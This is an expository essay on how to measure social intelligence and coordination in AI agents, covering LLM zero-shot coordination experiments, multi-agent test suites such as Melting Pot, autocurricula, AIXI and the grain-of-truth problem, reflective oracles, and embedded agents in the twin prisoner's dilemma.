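*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) used nine small cooperative games and found that much stronger models can also fail with unfamiliar partners. In one game, Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob, behind a wall, must guess which. The pair gains 10 points for a correct guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. Alice can signal with a light bulb without losing points, remove the wall and lose 5 points, or end the game and gain 1 point. Bob can decline to guess and gain half a point.

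If Alice and Bob share a code, the light earns them 10 points. But nothing in the game determines whether "on" means cat or dog. Suppose that Bob always guesses and reads the signal correctly with probability p. Signalling then earns an average of

10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10,

while removing the wall earns a certain 5. Alice should therefore signal only if p is above 0.75. With a stranger who is equally likely to use either code, p is 0.5 and signalling earns nothing on average.

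Models from different developers mostly failed to take the guaranteed 5 points and averaged well below 5. In one game, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, noted that neither meaning was inherently better but then decided that "on" usually means cat. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, playing Bob, decided that the natural meaning was dog.

Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 full marks for theory of mind, based partly on stories about what a character knows. The light-bulb game requires more, because a model has to act on its own uncertainty about what its partner will think. Hayler and colleagues caution that the models may have failed to notice that no shared code existed, which is a slightly different mistake from misjudging a partner.

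More capable models did not reliably do better. The fairly small Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think found the best strategy, while the much larger Qwen3-Max-Thinking switched on the light whichever animal it saw. Extra reasoning made Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 more likely to remove the wall, but GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than GPT-5.2 had. GPT-5.2 normally removed the wall in about 75% of games, but in only about 5% when the researchers told it that its partner was an identical copy. With that partner, it switched on the light for both animals, so the signal carried no information.

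Unlike the agents in the original lever game, language models can use the meanings of words to coordinate. In one game that depended on such clues, they did as well as people. But a clue can point to one choice while the rewards favour another. Hayler and colleagues had models write programs to play a lever game in which one lever gave a slightly higher reward than the others and another had a big red arrow on it. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the arrow in all six runs, while Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the higher reward. Either rule would work if both players followed it, but players who follow different rules will never match.

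When given a short instruction to avoid arbitrary conventions, the models consistently removed the wall. Grok 4.1 Fast failed less often in six of the nine games, and GPT-5.2 in five. But the instruction also made models too cautious in games where they could have worked out a code as they played. Like other-play, it depends on developers agreeing to use it, so the partners are not complete strangers.

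### Choosing the other agents

All these scores depend on which strangers the testers supply. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo (2018), in *Definition and properties to assess multi-agent environments as social intelligence tests*, put this dependence into their definition. For games with one partner, and ignoring which position each player takes, an agent's social intelligence is

S(π) = Σ w(μ) Σ v(ρ) R(π, ρ, μ),

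where R(π, ρ, μ) is the average reward of agent π with partner ρ in environment μ, w(μ) is the weight of the environment and v(ρ) is the weight of the partner. The full definition also covers larger groups, which may be divided into teams.

How agents rank can depend on the mix of partners used in the test. Suppose agent A scores 0.9 with honest partners and 0.2 with cheats, while agent B scores 0.6 with either. If 80% of partners are honest, A averages 0.76 and ranks above B. If only 40% are honest, A's average falls to 0.48 and B ranks first. Legg and Hutter's measure similarly depends on the choice of reference machine, and a social measure would also depend on the choice of partners.

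Testing agents with socially intelligent partners seems natural but is circular, because identifying such partners requires a measure of social intelligence, which in turn requires a set of agents. Hernández-Orallo had earlier suggested starting with any distribution of agents, giving more weight to those that do best with the rest, and repeating the process. He and Insa-Cabrera concede that it is hard to derive a definition or a practical test from this.

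Such a process can go wrong in the lever game. With partners that pull levers at random, each 1-point lever earns an average of 0.1, while the tenth earns 0.09. The first round therefore gives less weight to agents that pull the tenth lever, and each later round reduces their weight further, even though they would coordinate best with similar agents from elsewhere. Hu and colleagues tried training methods based on successive levels of reasoning about a partner, and none produced good cross-play scores in Hanabi. They say these methods were also bound to fail in the lever game.

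Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo list properties that a good social test should have. They think most multi-agent games at the time tested social intelligence together with many other abilities. The table compares their list with Melting Pot, which came later.

| Property | How far Melting Pot has it |
|---|---|
| The other agents affect what an agent does and earns | Largely, since DeepMind chose worlds where players depend on one another |
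| Anticipating others' cooperation or competition helps | In some worlds, such as rock-paper-scissors, where a player can watch what a rival collects |
| Scores distinguish between agents | Poorly in worlds where every method scores close to random |
| Scores have fixed limits | Only roughly, because the limits come from the random agent and the exploiter |
| No position has an advantage | Not in general, as version 2 added unequal roles |
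| Results are reliable | Uncertain, since the ranking changed between versions, though the algorithms and tests changed too |
| The test measures social ability and little else | Partly |
| Testing is efficient | New tests need little human labour, but each agent trained for a billion steps |

The weakest point is probably that the tests mix social ability with other skills. In the first version's cooking games, agents did no better than random even with their own training partners. They had not learned to cook, so their failure with strangers is not evidence of how they deal with others.

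Melting Pot avoids circular scoring by not rating its background players. DeepMind describes their behaviour and releases them, so a score measures performance with those particular players. This makes results easy to compare, but it also lets developers study the players in advance. Concordia's organisers kept their test players hidden and added the best entries to the test group, so teams could not prepare for every player their agents would meet. However, this made a team's score depend partly on who else entered.

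### Learners that teach one another

Nicholas Humphrey argued that apes grew cleverer because their rivals did. Joel Leibo and three colleagues made a similar argument about machines in *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (2019). An agent that has mastered its environment has nothing more to learn there until someone supplies a harder task. But when several agents learn together, each one's progress creates a new problem for the others. Leibo and his colleagues call this series of problems an autocurriculum because the learners produce it themselves.

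Melting Pot provides some support for this. In a few competitive worlds, exploiters that trained directly against strong test players did worse than agents that had trained only with one another. Leibo and colleagues explain that agents in self-play face opponents of similar ability that improve alongside them, whereas an exploiter faces experts from the start.

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes an OpenAI experiment in which agents played hide-and-seek in a simulated world with movable boxes and ramps. Hiders earned reward for staying out of sight and seekers for spotting them, but neither earned reward for using the objects. The seekers first learned to chase, and the hiders learned to build shelters out of boxes. The seekers then used ramps to climb over the walls, so the hiders learned to lock the ramps in place beforehand.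 Later, the seekers learned to ride on top of a box to reach a shelter, and the hiders responded by locking the boxes too.

To test whether the agents had learned anything more general, OpenAI trained them further on five new tasks. On three, including locking boxes in a particular order, they learned faster and ended with better scores than agents that started from scratch or had explored alone with a bonus for novelty. They had no advantage in counting objects or building a shelter around a target. The comparison with solitary explorers suggests that the agents learned something useful from competition itself. But the advantage was modest, and the new tasks used the same simulated physics and much the same objects, so this is weak evidence that interaction produces general ability.

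An autocurriculum can also cycle through the same strategies. In rock-paper-scissors, if one player always plays rock, its rival learns to play paper. The first player then learns to play scissors, and the rival switches to rock. Each change beats the opponent's current strategy, but neither player gets better at the game. In cooperative games, learning may stop, as it does in the lever game once two partners have settled on a lever that no stranger would guess.

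## A universal agent among other agents

Legg and Hutter avoided choosing tasks by including every computable environment. This might also remove the need to choose partners, because many of those environments contain other agents. Every player in Melting Pot and every language model is a program, so a game against any of them is computable and already counts towards universal intelligence. This suggests that social intelligence needs no separate measure.

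This argument has two problems. AIXI, the agent with the highest possible score, considers only environments that a program can simulate, which excludes any world containing a second AIXI. Legg and Hutter's framework also places the agent outside its environment, although other agents may be predicting it or even running the same program.

### The grain of truth

AIXI gives each environment an initial probability and revises it after every observation by Bayes' rule:

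new probability = old probability × (chance the environment gave the observation) / (chance AIXI gave it).

If AIXI initially gives an environment probability zero, no observation can raise it. If it gives the true environment a probability w above zero, its predictions converge to the truth, and its total expected prediction error over all time is at most log₂(1/w) bits. For example, an initial probability of 1/1,024 limits the total expected error to 10 bits. There is no limit when w is zero, as it is for an environment containing another AIXI, so nothing guarantees that two AIXIs will ever learn to predict each other.

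In 1993 the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer said that a player's beliefs contain a "grain of truth" if they initially give the other players' true policies a positive probability. They proved that if all players in an endlessly repeated game have such beliefs, know the game and choose optimally given their beliefs, they end up very close to a Nash equilibrium. In a Nash equilibrium, no player could gain by changing only their own policy.

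Such players are hard to construct, even without AIXI. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. They earn 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other nothing. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, consider repeated play with a small class of policies. Under each policy, a player cooperates until a fixed round, or until the other player defects, and then defects forever. A player who expects such an opponent should cooperate until just before the opponent seems likely to stop, and then defect. That plan is also in the class, so two such players can predict each other.

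Adding tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, breaks this arrangement because the best reply is no longer in the class. Adding that reply too gives the opponent a new policy to consider, which could change the opponent's own best reply to another policy outside the class, and so on. The grain-of-truth problem is to find a large class of policies that contains the best replies to itself.

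### Reflective oracles

Simulation doesn't solve the problem, because if each player runs the other's program to see what it will do, the first simulates the second simulating the first, and neither ever moves. Computer scientists often study such impossible calculations by imagining an oracle, a device that answers questions no program can. An ordinary oracle can answer questions about programs, but not about programs that consult the oracle. Answering questions about those requires a stronger oracle, and programs that consult the stronger oracle require one that is stronger still.

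Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano avoided this hierarchy in 2015 with the reflective oracle. It answers questions of the form "does program T output 1 with a probability greater than p?", where T may consult the same oracle. This seems to allow a paradox. Suppose a program asks the oracle whether the program itself is more likely to output 1 than 0, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Either definite answer would be false.

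The oracle avoids the contradiction by answering at random. If it answers "1 is more likely" with probability q, the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − q. If 1 − q were above one half, the oracle would always have to give that answer, so q would be 1 and the program would never output 1. A value below one half leads to a similar contradiction. The only consistent value is one half, where neither output is more likely and the oracle can give either answer.

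Leike and colleagues used the oracle to build a class that contains every program with access to it. Suppose an agent has two actions, worth V₁ and V₂ in expected reward on a scale from 0 to 1. It describes to the oracle a program that outputs 1 with probability

(V₁ − V₂ + 1) / 2

and asks whether this is above one half. If the actions are worth 0.7 and 0.4, the probability is 0.65, so the oracle says yes and the agent takes the first action. If they are worth the same, the oracle may answer at random, which costs the agent nothing. The agent's optimal policy is therefore a program with access to the oracle, and so belongs to the class of things that other agents consider possible.

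No program can calculate a reflective oracle's answers exactly, but Leike and colleagues showed that one can approach them. Their procedure keeps a table of rough answers to the first k questions, checks the table by running the relevant programs for k steps, and then extends it with one more question and finer precision. If it cannot extend the table consistently, it goes back and changes earlier entries. The answers eventually settle, but nobody can tell at any point how close they are to their final values.

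### Playing against an equal

A grain of truth doesn't ensure good play if the agents also have to learn which game they are in. Leike and colleagues illustrate this with matching pennies, in which the first player wins if two coins show the same side and the second wins if they differ. The second player always shows heads, while the first repeats heads, heads, tails for ever and wins two thirds of the rounds. Either could win every round by changing its pattern, but each has a dogmatic prior, like the one that keeps AIXI turning left, that stops it from trying a different pattern.

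If every agent uses Thompson sampling over the class above, the agents explore enough that, in any computable multi-agent environment, the probability that each is playing almost its best reply approaches 1. They still don't learn what would have happened in situations they never reach.

In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) found that the 2016 paper, which concentrated on unknown games and Thompson sampling, had not correctly proved its solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. That problem concerns ordinary Bayesian players in a known, repeated game. Wyeth and colleagues, who include Leike and Taylor, supply the proof and extend the oracle from yes/no outputs to larger sets of actions and observations. They find it surprising that their players can converge to equilibria that require randomness,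 as in matching pennies, since a Bayesian player has no general reason to randomise.

Universal agents can thus learn to play well against their equals, which removes one obstacle to including them in a universal measure. In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Demski and Garrabrant also call reflective oracles a very general solution to the grain-of-truth problem, but they warn that models of rational agents based on these oracles still have major limitations.

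### An agent inside its world

Universal intelligence scores every agent in the same set of environments. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma against a fixed player who cannot see the agent's move, defecting scores higher, whoever that player is. But if the other player is a copy of the agent, changing the agent also changes its opponent. A program that cooperates earns 3 because its copy cooperates too, while one that defects earns 1 because its copy also defects. No environment in Legg and Hutter's sum pairs whichever agent is being tested with a copy of itself, so an agent gets no particular credit for dealing well with its own copies.

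*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, by Alexander Meulemans and colleagues at Google, including Hutter, changes the framework to allow for this. They replace the environment with a "universe", a single program that generates both the agent's actions and its observations. An "embedded agent" assigns a probability to each possible universe and updates these probabilities after its own actions as well as its observations. Its actions are evidence of what kind of agent it is, and therefore of how similar agents will probably behave.

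An agent that predicts its own actions can also plan with less computation. It can look one step ahead and use its prediction of its own later behaviour to estimate the rest. As it learns to predict the improved behaviour that results, looking one step ahead amounts to planning two steps, then three, and so on. An earlier agent, Self-AIXI, planned this way, but its designers had not shown that it gave any probability to its own true policy. Wyeth and colleagues and Meulemans and colleagues separately supplied this missing result using reflective oracles. The argument that one-step planning eventually becomes optimal needs a further condition, which fails for the simplicity-weighted beliefs that universal agents use. Meulemans and colleagues therefore also study agents that plan further ahead as time goes on.

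### The twin prisoner's dilemma

Suppose two players meet for one round of the prisoner's dilemma, and one of them thinks that the other's choice will match hers with probability p, whichever she makes. Cooperating earns her 3 points if the choices match and nothing otherwise, so it is worth 3p. Defecting earns 1 if they match and 5 if they don't, so it is worth

p + 5(1 − p) = 5 − 4p.

Cooperating is therefore worth more if 3p > 5 − 4p, which means p is above 5/7 (about 0.71). With an exact twin, p is 1, so she expects 3 points from cooperating and 1 from defecting.

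An agent need not know that it is facing a copy of itself. Suppose two identical agents play repeatedly, care only about the current round, and each start with a probability of 0.1 that the other is a copy. Each expects a stranger to cooperate half the time, regardless of what happened in earlier rounds. A copy always makes the same move as the agent and a stranger does so half the time, so every matching move doubles the odds that the other is a copy.

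| Round | Odds that the other is a copy | p | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 9 | 0.55 | Defect |
| 2 | 2 to 9 | 0.59 | Defect |
| 3 | 4 to 9 | 0.65 | Defect |
| 4 | 8 to 9 | 0.74 | Cooperate |

Both agents make the same calculation, so their choices always match, and they cooperate from the fourth round on. Neither gives any weight to later rounds, so the prospect of retaliation does not influence them.

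Meulemans and colleagues analyse a more general case, in which the agents may start cooperating only after some number of rounds, or never. If some strangers always defect, a long run of mutual defection is weaker evidence that the other agent is a copy. With the paper's payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, if a fifth of strangers always defect, the agents eventually cooperate only if the initial probability that the other agent is a copy is above one sixth.

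They argue that Occam's razor supports a high initial probability, because a universe with two identical agents has a description only about half as long as one with two different agents. This comparison is misleading because it ignores how many different agents are possible. Suppose it takes 1,000 bits to describe one agent and 10 more to say that the other is the same. A universe with identical agents is then far more probable than one with any *particular* different agent, which takes about 2,000 bits to describe. But all the possible different agents together could outweigh the copy by up to about 1,000 to 1. Simplicity therefore guarantees that the probability of a copy isn't negligible, but not that it is high. If the odds of a copy start at about 1 to 1,000, the agents in the table need ten matching rounds before they cooperate.

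### Evidence and causes

A causal decision theorist would reject the calculation with p. The players choose separately, so neither choice affects the other. If the other player cooperates, defecting earns 5 instead of 3, and if the other player defects, it earns 1 instead of 0. If r is the probability that the other player cooperates, cooperating is worth 3r and defecting is worth 1 + 4r, which is always more. On this view, someone who cooperates because it would be good news about her twin is confusing a sign of a good outcome with a means of getting it. Avoiding the doctor because people who visit doctors are more often ill would be the same mistake.

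Meulemans and colleagues reply that this reasoning treats the agent's choice as independent of the other player's, although the two share an origin. Copies of one program cannot choose differently in the same situation, so one twin will not defect while the other cooperates. Less exact similarities are also common, because agents may share a base model or genes, or may have found the same solution to a similar problem. An agent that allows for such similarities predicts at least as well, averaged over its own initial beliefs, as one that treats itself and its environment as unrelated. Meulemans and colleagues also choose evidential decision theory because present AI models estimate the quantity it uses, which is what usually follows an action, and can't easily work out the effect of intervening on that action.

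A causal decision theorist can accept that the twins will choose alike, predict that both will defect, and still think that defecting is the better choice for each, so the point about prediction doesn't settle the dispute. The doctor example doesn't settle it either, because someone who already knows her symptoms learns nothing more about her health from deciding to make an appointment.

Both sides agree that a designer who writes one program for both players should make it cooperate, because her decision causes both choices. They disagree about what the program should do if it reasons for itself once the game has begun. The theorems about embedded agents assume the evidential answer, so they can't support it.

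### Embedded equilibria

Mutual cooperation between twins is not a Nash equilibrium, because either could gain by defecting if the other's choice stayed the same. Meulemans and colleagues therefore define two new kinds of equilibrium. In a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, each agent's policy is the best one given its own beliefs about the universe, including how its choices relate to those of others, and nothing that happens contradicts those beliefs. In an *embedded equilibrium*, all agents also agree on how the others would behave if an agent departed from its policy.

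Their convergence theorems require a grain of truth about the whole universe, including the agent itself. All the theorems except the one about predictions also require a "grain of uncertainty", meaning the agent gives nonzero probability to every possible history and action. An agent certain that it will cooperate cannot work out what defecting would be evidence of, because the calculation would divide by zero.

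| Setting | Further assumptions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Any universe | None | Predictions of the agent's own actions and observations converge to the truth |
| An endlessly repeated game | Agents choose optimally, see every action and know their own payoffs | Play comes as close as one likes to a subjective embedded equilibrium |
| The same game | As above, and all agents start with the same beliefs | Play comes as close as one likes to an embedded equilibrium |
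| Any environment with several agents, including hidden information | Agents choose optimally | Play comes as close as one likes to a subjective embedded equilibrium in which private histories may be correlated |

The theorems are useful only if some agents can meet their conditions. Meulemans and colleagues prove that some can, even if they consider every computable universe possible. One proof adapts reflective oracles, and another uses a new oracle that answers questions about the agents' own method of prediction. Unlike a reflective oracle, which may assign an arbitrary output to a program that runs for ever without producing one, the new oracle assigns such a program no output. However, the new oracle requires all agents to start with the same beliefs. Each agent can also consult it only a limited number of times per action, so none can plan over an infinite future.

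An equilibrium can depend on beliefs that no experience will test. Suppose an agent is almost certain that both players will cooperate. If it puts all the remaining probability on both defecting, then its own defection would be evidence that the other player defects too, so cooperating is best. If it instead puts that probability on defecting while the other player cooperates, it expects 5 points from defecting, and cooperating is no longer best. The remaining probability can be arbitrarily small, so two agents with these different beliefs can expect almost the same events but should still choose differently.

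The difficulty is worse when agents don't know how rewards work. Meulemans and colleagues prove that any set of non-random policies, however foolish, then forms a subjective embedded equilibrium for some set of beliefs. For instance, a dogmatic prior can make an agent stick to any such policy. Convergence to such an equilibrium shows that the agents' predictions fit what they see, but not that the agents play well. Meulemans and colleagues suggest adapting Thompson sampling, which Leike and colleagues used for ordinary agents, to embedded ones, but leave this for later work.

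In the same general setting, the subjective equilibria of embedded agents are also mathematically identical to those of ordinary agents. An ordinary agent can learn to cooperate with its twin if it wrongly believes that its environment copies its moves. The embedded agent behaves the same way but has a true explanation for it. The new framework's advantage here is that its agents have more natural beliefs, since it produces no behaviour that the old one couldn't.

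### From ideal agents to present models

Meulemans and colleagues describe their agents as a theoretical "model organism" for current AI systems. A language model acting as an agent predicts a sequence containing both its actions and the responses it receives, much as an embedded agent does. Copies of the same model may also have to interact, so the twin prisoner's dilemma is more realistic for them than for people.

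The comparison is only an analogy. The ideal agents consider every computable universe, update their beliefs perfectly, and consult an oracle that no program can fully compute. Nobody has proved that a trained network assigns positive probability to the policies of the agents it meets. The theorems also show that agents will come close to equilibrium in finite time, but not how long that takes. Meulemans and colleagues point out that developers usually treat a model's ability to predict as a starting point for further training, which then reinforces whatever worked in the past. An embedded agent would instead use its predictions to prepare for how other agents will change.

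Information about a copy may not be enough for current models either. In the light-bulb game, GPT-5.2 relied on its copy to interpret a signal that carried no information.
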